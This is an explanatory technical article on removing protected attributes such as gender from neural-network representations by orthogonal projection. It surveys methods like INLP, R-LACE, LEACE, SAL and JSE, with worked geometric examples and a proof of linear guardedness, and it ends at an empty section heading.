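# Splitting a Representation into a Protected-Attribute Part and an Orthogonal Remainder

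## What does it mean to split a representation into a concept part and a remainder?

A neural network turns each text or image it receives into a vector of d numbers, called the input's representation or embedding, and the system does all its later processing from that vector. A property of the input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, may show up in the representation mostly along a few directions. If so, one can write the representation as the sum of a concept part, which is a combination of those directions, and a remainder at right angles to them. One can then delete or change the concept part while leaving the remainder alone, either to find out how the property affects the system's decisions or to keep it from affecting them.

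### Representations, classifiers and protected attributes

Word vectors of the 2010s typically had 300 coordinates, and those from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, have 768 or more. A single coordinate rarely has its own meaning. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, point out that information about an attribute is spread over all the coordinates, so deleting one coordinate can't remove gender.

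A classifier takes the representation and assigns the input to a class. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, gives every coordinate a weight and computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the representation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class when there are two classes, and when there are more, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest. Training a linear classifier on fixed representations takes little compute and is common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how medical researchers now share representations of chest X-rays instead of the images, and the recipients train small classifiers on them.

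A protected attribute, written Z, is a labelled property whose influence on a classifier is in question. Gender and race are the usual examples, but it can be any property that someone has reason to keep out of a decision. In the chest X-ray case, the classifier detects collapsed lungs, and the attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past invasive treatment. "Concept" refers to any such property, including harmless ones like whether a verb is singular or plural.

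### The Bias in Bios dataset

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of online biographies that has since become a standard test for methods that remove gender from representations. The researchers searched sixteen crawls of the public web for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. After removing duplicates, they had 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). They used 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. The classifier predicts the occupation from the biography without its first sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns and so has only two values, a simplification that the researchers acknowledge leaves some people out.

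They measured bias with the true-positive rate, which for female surgeons is the share whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The gender gap for an occupation is the women's rate minus the men's. Across three types of classifier, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in the occupation was 0.82 to 0.86. This pattern makes existing imbalances worse. For example, if women are 30% of an occupation and the classifier correctly labels 60% of them but 80% of the men, women make up only 24% of the people it labels correctly.

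De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the biographies. The gaps shrank but did not close, and the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74, because other words in a biography are associated with gender too. Rewriting each text as if it described someone of the other gender would be more thorough, but it is slow, and for some texts and attributes nobody can say what the rewritten version should be. Changing the representation instead avoids both problems, if we can find the attribute there.

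### The geometry of the split

A linear subspace V of the representation space is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. Adding two vectors in V, or scaling one, gives another vector in V. The orthogonal complement V⊥ contains every vector perpendicular to all of V. The dimensions of V and V⊥ add up to d, the dimension of the representation space. The concept subspace usually has very few dimensions. For an attribute with k values, Lemberger and Saillenfest use a subspace of k − 1 dimensions, so gender with two labels takes up one dimension out of several hundred.

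In a two-dimensional example, two groups of equal size, A and B, have means (1,0) and (−1,0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, so points further to the right also tend to be higher. The group means differ only horizontally, so we choose the horizontal axis as V, which makes the vertical axis V⊥. The point x = (2,1), a member of group A, splits into the concept part x∥ = (2,0) and the remainder x⊥ = (0,1).

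The split of x along these two subspaces is unique. Georgia Tech's *Orthogonal Projections*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. Suppose x = u + v and x = u′ + v′, with u and u′ in V and v and v′ in V⊥. Rearranging gives u − u′ = v′ − v. The left side is in V and the right side is in V⊥, so this one vector is in both subspaces and is orthogonal to itself. Its squared length is therefore zero, so it is the zero vector, which means u = u′ and v = v′.

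If u₁, …, uₘ are vectors of length 1 that are at right angles to each other and span V, then the concept part is x∥ = (x·u₁)u₁ + … + (x·uₘ)uₘ, and the remainder is x⊥ = x − x∥. In matrix form, x∥ = Px and x⊥ = (I − P)x, where I is the identity matrix. (Many papers on erasure instead use P for the matrix that produces the remainder.) In the example, P has rows (1,0) and (0,0).

A matrix P is an orthogonal projection exactly when P² = P and P is symmetric. The first property means that projecting a second time changes nothing, and any matrix with this property is a projection. The symmetry follows from the right angle between the two parts. For all vectors x and y, the projection Px must be perpendicular to the remainder y − Py, so Pᵀ(I − P) = 0, or Pᵀ = PᵀP. Since PᵀP equals its own transpose, P does as well. A projection that isn't symmetric is called oblique. For example, the matrix with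 rows (1,1) and (0,0) splits (2,1) into (3,0) and a remainder of (−1,1), which are not perpendicular.

With an orthogonal split, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of x, because the cross term 2x∥·x⊥ in the expansion of ‖x∥ + x⊥‖² is zero. In the example, 5 = 4 + 1, whereas the oblique pieces have squared lengths 9 and 2, which add up to 11. For the same reason, x⊥ is the point of V⊥ nearest to x: the squared distance from x to any other point of V⊥ is ‖x∥‖² plus the squared distance from x⊥ to that point. Deleting the concept part is therefore the smallest change to x, in Euclidean distance, that removes its entire component in the concept directions.

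The concept part and the remainder lie in perpendicular directions, but they can still be correlated in the data. Within group A, the expected horizontal coordinate rises by half a unit for each unit of height, so a point's remainder carries some information about its concept part.

### How a linear score divides

The score of a linear classifier splits along with the representation, because w·(x∥ + x⊥) = w·x∥ + w·x⊥. Suppose the classifier in the example is f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂, which has weights (1,2). For x = (2,1) the score is 4. The concept part (2,0) contributes 2, and the remainder (0,1) contributes the other 2. If the classifier also has a constant term b, that term belongs to neither part.

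These shares are measured from the origin, which in the example is also the mean of all the data. When the mean is elsewhere, one has to choose a reference point. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of image classifiers, breaks a class score into contributions from several concepts plus a residual. Its reference point is an artificial input about which the network is highly uncertain. Each concept's contribution is the difference in concept content between the image and the reference, multiplied by a fixed factor for that concept.

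The contributions of the two parts add up only as scores, not as probabilities. If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 4 becomes 98%, and the remainder's score of 2 alone becomes 88%. The other 10 percentage points can't usefully be attributed to the concept part, because its score alone would also give 88%. With a nonlinear classifier, even the scores don't add up. If the score is the product x₁x₂, the point (2,1) scores 2, but each of its parts scores 0.

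Even for a linear score, the shares depend on the coordinates. Suppose we replace the first coordinate of every point with the sum x₁ + x₂ and keep the second. This loses no information and leaves the group means unchanged, and a classifier that adds the two new coordinates gives every point its old score. But x becomes (3,1), and its score of 4 now splits into 3 from the concept part and 1 from the remainder. In the old coordinates, this is the oblique split into (3,0) and (−1,1). Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out the general point that an invertible linear change of coordinates maps lines to lines and subspaces to subspaces but does not preserve angles. Researchers normally use the coordinates the network supplies, but this is a convention, and a statement like "half the score comes from gender" depends on it.

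### The linear subspace hypothesis

This arithmetic works for any subspace, including one picked at random. We can interpret the split in terms of gender only if V is where the representation encodes gender. The linear subspace hypothesis is that, for a given concept, some linear subspace V contains all the information the representation holds about that concept.

The idea comes from work on word vectors. Researchers had noticed in the early 2010s that differences between word vectors correspond to relations between words, so that "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that in 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News text, "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such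 as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference vector of each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that one direction accounted for most of their variance. For random vectors, the variance falls off gradually from one direction to the next. They took g as the unit vector in that one direction and wrote every word vector as w = w_g + w⊥, where w_g = (w·g)g. This is the split described above with a one-dimensional V, and their formulas also allow for more dimensions.

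They first used the split to measure how much gender contributes to the similarity between two words. The word "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", and by comparing the similarity of "receptionist" and "softball" before and after removing the gender component w_g, they attributed 67% of it to gender. They then used the split to change the word vectors. They deleted w_g from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled what was left to length 1, while words like "father" kept their gender component.

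Bolukbasi and colleagues assumed that the bias was linear but did not test this assumption. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested it in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* by building a version of the method that can also capture nonlinear structure. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias in word vectors well. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) note in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that the linear subspace hypothesis can apply to any concept, and Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) state it for language models in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, with grammatical number as their main case.

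The linear representation hypothesis does not have much support as a general law about neural networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many features that researchers have found along straight directions, including gender, sentiment and truthfulness, and several that form other shapes. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This refutes the idea that every concept is a single direction, but a circle fits inside a plane, so a two-dimensional subspace V is still possible. The choice of label also matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when they were "my stone" and "your stone". Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the hypothesis holds makes sense only for a stated model,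 layer, feature and dataset. Anyone who wants to split representations by gender or race therefore needs to check the hypothesis each time, and success with word vectors is weak evidence that it holds in a different network.

### Explaining a classifier and making it fairer

People remove concepts from representations for interpretability and for fairness, the two reasons given in *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), a paper on a method of erasure.

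To explain a classifier, one keeps it fixed, changes the concept part of its input and observes the output. Lemberger and Saillenfest model this as a chain, Z → X → Ŷ, in which the attribute affects the representation and the representation determines the prediction. They intervene on the representation. The experiment is necessary because an attribute can be present in a representation without affecting the prediction. If the classifier in the running example had weights (0,2) instead of (1,2), the two groups would still be as far apart horizontally, but the score of x would be 2 regardless of its concept part.

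To make a system fairer, people change the representations permanently and often train a new classifier on them. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) applies the orthogonal projection this way to models that combine images and text, and warns that it may also remove information the task needs when the attribute and the task overlap. *FairSplit* (2026) builds the split into training. A mask of ones and zeros assigns each coordinate to either a "fair" or a "sensitive" space, training pushes information about the attribute into the sensitive space, and the classifier receives only the fair coordinates. Such a mask is an orthogonal projection with V aligned to the coordinate axes.

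Explaining a classifier requires a more precise V than making it fairer does. Suppose that the concept subspace for gender also captures some hospital vocabulary, because many of the women in the training biographies are nurses. This would make a fairer classifier somewhat less accurate, which is tolerable, but it would make an explanation wrong, because the effect of the word "hospital" would be attributed to gender.

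## How is the concept subspace found from labelled examples?

Most methods take representations x₁, …, xₙ with attribute labels z₁, …, zₙ and produce a few perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept subspace V. To check the result, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute, on the remainders. If V contains everything a linear probe can use, the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. In the example with groups A and B, this happens when V is the horizontal axis, but some well-known methods choose a different line.

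### Differences between paired words

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the principal components of the differences between paired words. The first component is the unit vector u that maximises the sum of its squared dot products with these differences. It is the top eigenvector of DᵀD, where D is the matrix whose rows are the differences. Each later component maximises the same sum among unit vectors orthogonal to all the earlier components. The concept subspace V is the span of the first m components.

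Biographies don't come in such pairs, and even for words a handful of pairs misses a lot. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male and 7,500 as female by their position along the direction from "she" to "he", and a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. After they deleted ten directions, the differences of ten gendered pairs including "he" and "she", the probe's accuracy was still 80.7%. Deleting ten directions learned from the labelled words instead lowered it to 54.4%. Words at the two ends of the he–she line evidently differ in many other ways, few of which would occur to someone writing a list of pairs. In a later test on the same vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues found that deleting up to ten principal components of the pair differences had no significant effect on the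 probe.

### Differences between group means

With labels for a whole dataset, one can average the representations in each group and subtract one mean from the other. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) calls this Mean Projection. For two groups with means μ_A and μ_B, V is the line along w = μ_A − μ_B. Removing each representation's component along w makes the two means identical, because they differed only along w.

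In the example, w = (2,0), so V is the horizontal axis. The remainder of each point is its height, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, so a probe can only guess the group. For k groups, the method takes k − 1 differences between group means. For male, female and neutral words, for example, Haghighatkhah and colleagues subtract the male and female means separately from the neutral mean. The two differences are not usually perpendicular, so one has to find an orthonormal basis of their span before projecting.

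A few extreme points can pull a mean away from most of its group, so removing the direction between the two means can leave most of the two groups separated. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore also propose using Tukey medians. The Tukey depth of a point is the smallest number of data points on one side of any hyperplane through it, counting those on the hyperplane, and a Tukey median is a point of greatest depth. They prove that after the direction between the two medians is removed, every linear classifier misclassifies at least as many points as the smaller of the two medians' depths. For a group of n points in d dimensions, the median's depth is at least n/(d + 1). With 7,500 words per group and 300 dimensions, this guarantees only 25 errors among 15,000 words. They also show that for some datasets no single projection can do much better than this guarantee. They recommend the means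 because Tukey medians take a great deal of computation in high dimensions.

### The weights of a trained classifier

Another way to find a concept direction is to train a linear classifier to predict the attribute and use its weight vector. Deleting the component of each representation along this vector doesn't stop a new classifier from predicting the attribute, even though the original classifier's score depends only on that component.

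In the example, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to S⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B), where S is the covariance matrix within each group. These weights point in the direction (2,−1). Height alone carries no information about the group, but within each group higher points tend to be further right, so subtracting half of a point's height from its horizontal coordinate cancels some of the noise. The classifier is right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses the horizontal coordinate alone.

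Suppose we delete the direction (2,−1). The point x = (2,1) splits into a supposed concept part (1.2,−0.6) and a remainder (0.8,1.6). The group means become (0.2,0.4) and (−0.2,−0.4), which are 0.89 apart, down from 2. Along the remaining line, each group has a standard deviation of 1.18, so a new probe scores about 65%. The weight vector is 27 degrees away from the difference of the means, so deleting its direction leaves the part of that difference perpendicular to it.

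Linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, has the same flaw. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define its subspace as the span of the eigenvectors of S⁻¹S_b, where S_b is the covariance between groups. For two groups, this subspace is again spanned by S⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B). They found the same pattern in BERT's representations of the biographies, where the subspace spanned by a classifier's weights contained all the gender information a probe could read, but much of it was also readable outside that subspace.

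Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out another problem with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that choose the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. If the groups can be completely separated, only the outermost points of each group determine the boundary. Two datasets with the same outlines therefore get the same weight vector, even if most of the points in one are clustered in a corner. Removing that vector's direction from the data may mix the groups thoroughly in one dataset but leave most of their points separated in the other.

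### Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues knew that a single classifier was not enough, and their solution in *Null It Out* was to repeat the procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current representations.
2. Delete its weight vector from every representation. (With more than two attribute values there are several weight vectors, and all of them go.)
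3. Repeat with the new representations until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

The representations no longer vary along the deleted directions, so each new weight vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The combined map is therefore an orthogonal projection, and V is the span of all the weight vectors. Multiplying many projection matrices accumulates rounding errors, so the published code recomputes the projection from the full list of directions each round.

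In the running example, the second round finds the only direction left, (1,2), and deletes it. The probe's accuracy then drops to 50%, but only because every point is now at the origin. INLP has deleted the whole plane, including the height, which by itself carried no information about the group.

In high dimensions the result is less drastic, but it can still lower accuracy on the main task. On GloVe, 35 rounds reduced the probe's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. For the biographies in Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 SVMs in sequence on BERT representations. Each SVM used biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be undetectable across the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses. The typical gap between men's and women's true-positive rates fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and the occupation classifier's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

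They took the large number of rounds as evidence that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. A finding by Haghighatkhah and colleagues casts doubt on this. INLP raised the correlation between GloVe vector similarities and human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection left it at 0.373. Deleting random directions after Mean Projection gave the same improvement as INLP. So at least this improvement came from deleting many directions, regardless of whether they encoded gender.

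### R-LACE and the minimax game

The LessWrong forum post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes the puzzle in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A classifier could tell from the model's internal vectors, with 95% accuracy, whether a sentence was about a man or a woman. Deleting the classifier's direction still left enough information for a new classifier to reach 90%. Deleting a different single direction reduced accuracy to about 50%. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees.

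Shauli Ravfogel, first author on both INLP and the method that found the better direction, replied that the observation had been "highly surprising" to his group too. They had started the second project to prove that INLP was optimal, and found that it isn't for classification. He explained that the direction that encodes a concept most saliently need not be the one whose removal hides the concept. The two directions do coincide for some other goals. For example, removing the direction that explains the most variance also reduces the explained variance most.

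The second method, R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure), searches directly for the deletion that does the most damage. Ravfogel and colleagues set it up as a game between a classifier with weights θ and an orthogonal projection P that deletes m dimensions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ).

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Training chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimize the total loss and the projection P to maximize it. INLP only minimizes the loss over θ, then removes the directions that the resulting classifier uses.

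With squared error as the loss, the game has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the mean-centred representations, and let z be the vector of labels, coded as +1 and −1 for two equal groups. The best direction to delete is Xᵀz, the covariance between the representation and the label. The first round of INLP would instead delete the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀz. In the running example, Xᵀz has direction (1,0) and the regression weights have direction (2,−1). The inverse matrix corrects for correlations between the coordinates, which makes the regression more accurate but turns the weights away from the difference of the means.

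Ravfogel and colleagues know of no exact solution for the logistic loss, which is standard for classification. The set of projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. For example, averaging the projections onto the horizontal and vertical axes gives a matrix that halves every vector. They therefore enlarge the set to include all such averages. This larger set, called the Fantope, consists of the symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). The algorithm alternates between a small step in θ that lowers the loss and a small step in P that raises it. After each step in P, it moves P back to the nearest point of the Fantope. In their experiments, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

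On GloVe, deleting one dimension was enough to lower the probe's accuracy from 100% to almost 50%, while INLP had still not reached that level after deleting 20 dimensions. The table gives the results for BERT representations of the biographies, compressed to 300 dimensions beforehand. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time.

| Deleted from BERT | Gender probe | Occupation classifier |
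|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1 dimension, INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 dimensions, INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| 1 dimension, R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |

These figures undercut the earlier belief that gender takes up hundreds of dimensions. INLP needed that many because it kept choosing the wrong ones.

### The column space of the cross-covariance

The exact solution for squared error suggests computing the subspace directly from the covariance, without the game. For an attribute with any number k of values, each label can be represented as a one-hot vector with k entries, 1 for the value that applies and 0 elsewhere. The d × k cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ contains the covariance of each coordinate of the representation with each entry of the label. Lemberger and Saillenfest take V to be the column space of this matrix, which is the set of all linear combinations of its columns.

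The columns have a simple form. If a share p_j of the examples has the value j, and these examples have mean μ_j, then column j is p_j(μ_j − μ), where μ is the mean of all the data. So each column points from the overall mean to the mean of one group. The overall mean is the weighted average of the group means, so the columns add up to zero:

Σⱼ p_j(μ_j − μ) = μ − μ = 0.

Each column is therefore the negative of the sum of the others, so the k columns span at most k − 1 dimensions. Two group means lie on a line, and three lie in a plane. The dimension can be lower still, for example if three means fall on one line.

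In the running example, the columns are (0.5,0) and (−0.5,0), so V is the horizontal axis. Deleting V lowers the probe's accuracy from 88% to 50% in one step and leaves every point's height unchanged. In general, V is spanned by the differences between the group means, so the method agrees with Mean Projection. Deleting V always makes the remainder's cross-covariance with the labels zero, and *LEACE* proves that this is necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear classifier from exploiting the remainder. Computing V takes one pass through the data and one small matrix factorisation, and requires no classifier training.

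Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, earlier used the same matrix in a method called spectral attribute removal (SAL). They apply a singular value decomposition, which finds pairs of unit vectors u and v that maximize the covariance between u·x and v·z, with each u orthogonal to the earlier u's and each v to the earlier v's. That covariance is the pair's singular value. SAL deletes the directions of the first m u vectors, where m is the smallest number for which the first singular value exceeds the (m+1)th by a chosen factor. If m equals the number of nonzero singular values, this deletes the whole column space. With a smaller m, some covariance with the attribute remains.

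One result in the SAL paper looks inconsistent with the rule of k − 1 dimensions. On GloVe, with two genders, deleting one direction did not change the probe's accuracy, and deleting two brought it to 50.2%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also note that SAL generally needs two projections where their method needs one. A likely reason is that the data were not centred. The SAL paper's formula, the average of xzᵀ over the examples, equals the covariance only if the data have mean zero, which the paper assumes. If the formula is applied to one-hot labels without subtracting the mean, the columns become p_jμ_j, which no longer add up to zero.

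Centring can matter a lot, as the running example shows. If every point is shifted up by 5, the group means become (1,5) and (−1,5). The uncentred columns are then (0.5,2.5) and (−0.5,2.5), and the first singular vector is vertical. Deleting that direction removes the shared offset, but a probe can still predict the group with 84% accuracy. A second deletion removes the difference between the groups, but it also removes the only dimension left.

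### When the attribute and the task are correlated

The cross-covariance captures every average difference between the groups, including hospital vocabulary that appears because many of the women are nurses. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) introduces JSE, a method meant to keep such material out of V by estimating one subspace for the attribute and another for the task at the same time.

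They illustrate the problem with artificial data in 20 dimensions. The first coordinate determines the probability of the attribute label, the second determines the probability of the task label, and the two coordinates have correlation ρ. When ρ = 0.8, examples with and without the attribute differ on average along (1, 0.8, 0, …, 0), so deleting that direction damages the task coordinate. Given enough data, a classifier trained to predict the attribute would find the correct direction, (1, 0, …, 0). But after INLP deletes this direction, the task coordinate still predicts the attribute through the correlation, so a later round deletes it too.

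This is the reverse of the two-group example, where the means gave the right answer and the classifier's weights did not. The results differ because the data arise differently. In the two-group example, group membership shifts the representation, so the group means show the effect of the attribute. In the artificial data of Holstege and colleagues, the features determine the label, so regressing the label on the features recovers them. Lemberger and Saillenfest explicitly assume that the attribute affects the representation. For real text, it's often unclear which description fits better.

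JSE trains two logistic regressions together, one for the attribute and one for the task, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular. The attribute vector may still contain some task information, because the task can occupy several dimensions. An inner loop therefore removes the task vector from the representations and retrains both regressions, repeating until it finds no further task directions. The attribute vector that remains becomes the first basis vector of V. An outer loop removes this vector from the original representations and starts over to find the next one.

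Statistical tests determine when to stop adding directions to V. A direction enters V only if it predicts the attribute both better than guessing the most common label and better than it predicts the task. INLP has a version of the first condition but not the second.

Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which attribute and task were correlated, and tested them on data without the correlation. JSE beat INLP, R-LACE and LEACE on the artificial data and on two sets of photographs, especially when the correlation was strong. In one set of photographs, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the attribute was whether the background was water or land. On pairs of sentences, where the task was to detect contradictions and the attribute was a "!!" at the end, JSE did only about as well as R-LACE and LEACE. They suspect that BERT mixes the two concepts during training,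 which would violate the assumption that the concepts' subspaces are perpendicular.

JSE is designed to keep any direction that predicts the task better than it predicts the attribute. When the task and attribute are correlated, a probe can use these directions to predict the attribute. This is acceptable if the goal is to learn what gender itself contributes to a decision, but not if the goal is to prevent gender from being predicted.

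### Working without attribute labels

Companies and researchers often lack attribute labels for legal or privacy reasons. Sometimes they have a list of attribute values but don't know which value belongs to which input. For that case, *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023) proposes a variant of SAL that alternates between guessing which value belongs to each input and recomputing the directions to delete.

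Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, do without attribute values altogether. Their method, H-SAL, replaces the label with a text that people have written about themselves. An encoder turns this text into a vector h, and the method computes the matrix

Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢhᵢᵀ

and deletes its first m left singular vectors, as SAL does. Nothing limits V to k − 1 dimensions any more, since that limit comes from the one-hot labels. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) gives the corresponding count for LEACE: labels for K clusters of documents allow at most K − 1 dimensions, while N continuous features allow N. Someone using H-SAL has to choose m by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values or, if they decline smoothly, by deciding how much accuracy on the task to give up. In their main experiments, Shao and colleagues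 set m to 50.

The data came from four question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, and the task was to predict from an answer's text whether users had rated it as helpful. H-SAL used the "About me" text from the answer writer's profile. The gap is how much the classifier's true-positive rates differed between groups of writers, averaged over BERT and two larger language models. On the programming site Stack Overflow, H-SAL reduced the gap between writers from different countries from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points. SAL, which used the country labels, reduced it to 3.4, and deleting 50 random directions reduced it only to 10.8. When writers were grouped by similar display names, H-SAL left the smallest gap on all four sites.

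Other attributes gave weaker results. The gender gap on Stack Overflow rose from only 0.3 points to 1.5. On the site about the English language, H-SAL reduced the gap between more and less active users from 9.6 to 6.5 points, while SAL reduced it to 3.6. H-SAL also lowered accuracy more than SAL did. In the test by country on the mathematics site, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with H-SAL and to 60.9% with SAL. Guessing gives 50%, so H-SAL removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. A less accurate classifier may show smaller gaps for that reason alone.

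H-SAL assumes that the profile text and the representation share the same information about the attribute. If they covary for an unrelated reason, such as both reflecting an interest in graphics cards, the method deletes directions that have nothing to do with the attribute. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correlation between representation and attribute from the two correlations that involve the text. Even when the relevant directions line up perfectly, the bound guarantees a positive correlation only if the other two are strong. If both are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62, but if both are 0.7, it can be zero. Checking the assumption for a particular attribute requires at least a small labelled sample.

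## When can no linear classifier read the attribute from the remainder?

In the two-group example, deleting the column space of the cross-covariance reduced the linear probe to guessing. A theorem in *LEACE* explains why this works for any dataset and any number of groups. The theorem is about the average loss of linear predictors, so even a linear classifier's decisions can still differ between the groups.

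### Linear guardedness

A linear predictor of the attribute computes one score for each attribute value, η(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. The loss is ℓ(η, z) when the true value is z. The theorem covers every non-negative loss that is convex in the scores, meaning that the loss at the average of two score vectors is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy (the logistic loss extended to several classes) are both convex. The error rate is not convex, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a score crosses the threshold.

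A constant predictor has W = 0 and ignores the representation. With two equal groups and cross-entropy loss, the best constant predictor gives each group a probability of one half, and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A representation X linearly guards the attribute Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. *LEACE* proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

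- X linearly guards Z.
- All groups have the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every entry of the one-hot label.
- Every linear score has the same average in all groups.

The first condition involves infinitely many predictors and losses, but checking the second only requires computing a few averages. The second and third are equivalent because column j of Σ_XZ is p_j(μ_j − μ), which is zero exactly when μ_j equals the overall mean μ. The second implies the fourth because the average of w·x + b in group j is w·μ_j + b. Conversely, the fourth implies the second because each coordinate of x is a linear score.

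### Why equal means leave nothing to learn

The central step uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Suppose every group has mean μ, and take any linear predictor. Within group j,

E[ℓ(WX + b, j) | Z = j] ≥ ℓ(E[WX + b | Z = j], j) = ℓ(Wμ + b, j).

The inequality is Jensen's, and the equality holds because the predictor is linear and the group's mean is μ. Averaging over the groups shows that the predictor's expected loss is at least that of the predictor that always outputs Wμ + b. The best constant predictor does at least as well as that one, so no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor.

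In the running example, the remainder of each point is its height h, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. Label group A as +1 and group B as −1, and predict the label with wh + b. The expected squared error is w² + b² + 1, which has a minimum of 1 when w and b are both 0, so the best linear predictor ignores the height. Before the deletion, the best linear predictor had an error of 0.43.

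Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor beats the constants. Start a cross-entropy probe at the best constant predictor, which gives each group j its share p_j as a probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of score j is then

E[(p_j − Z_j)X] = p_jμ − p_jμ_j = −p_j(μ_j − μ),

where Z_j is entry j of the one-hot label. This is column j of Σ_XZ with its sign reversed. If the column isn't zero, a small step along it lowers the loss. The columns of the cross-covariance are therefore the directions in which the probe starts to learn. In the example it starts out horizontally, although its weights end up along (2,−1).

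For squared error, the equivalence between guardedness and zero covariance also holds for numerical attributes such as age. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, builds on this equivalence and treats changing a concept as controlling its cross-covariance with the representation.

### Which maps guard the attribute

Suppose we replace every representation x with Mx + c, for some matrix M and vector c. Covariance is linear and ignores constants, so

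Cov(MX + c, Z) = MΣ_XZ.

The new representation therefore guards Z exactly when MΣ_XZ = 0, that is, when the kernel of M (the set of vectors that M sends to zero) contains every column of Σ_XZ.

The orthogonal split satisfies this condition. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto V, the column space of Σ_XZ. The remainder is (I − P)x, so M = I − P. The columns of Σ_XZ lie in V, so P leaves them unchanged, and (I − P)Σ_XZ = Σ_XZ − Σ_XZ = 0.

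Mean Projection meets this condition, and so does SAL if it deletes every direction with a nonzero singular value, although according to *LEACE* the papers that introduced these methods could not prove it. Deleting the probe's weight direction (2,−1) does not meet the condition, because it sends the column (0.5,0) to (0.1,0.2) rather than to zero.

Only the kernel matters, so we can choose freely where M sends everything else. The oblique split in the first section, which left (−1,1) as the remainder of (2,1), sends the horizontal axis to zero like the orthogonal split, so it hides the group from a linear classifier just as well. *LEACE* uses this freedom to find the map that changes the data least on average, while Lemberger and Saillenfest keep the orthogonal projection.

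Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, reached the same condition while trying to compress data into a few dimensions that keep as much variance as possible but hide each person's group. Ideally, every function of the compressed data, linear or not, would be independent of the group. For some datasets no projection achieves this, so they required only that linear functions be uncorrelated with the group, which makes the group means equal. They prove that, with unlimited data, this weaker requirement implies the original one if both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. If the groups in the running example are normal, the heights therefore have the same distribution in both, and no classifier, linear or not, can use them to predict the group.

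### Equal averages, unequal decisions

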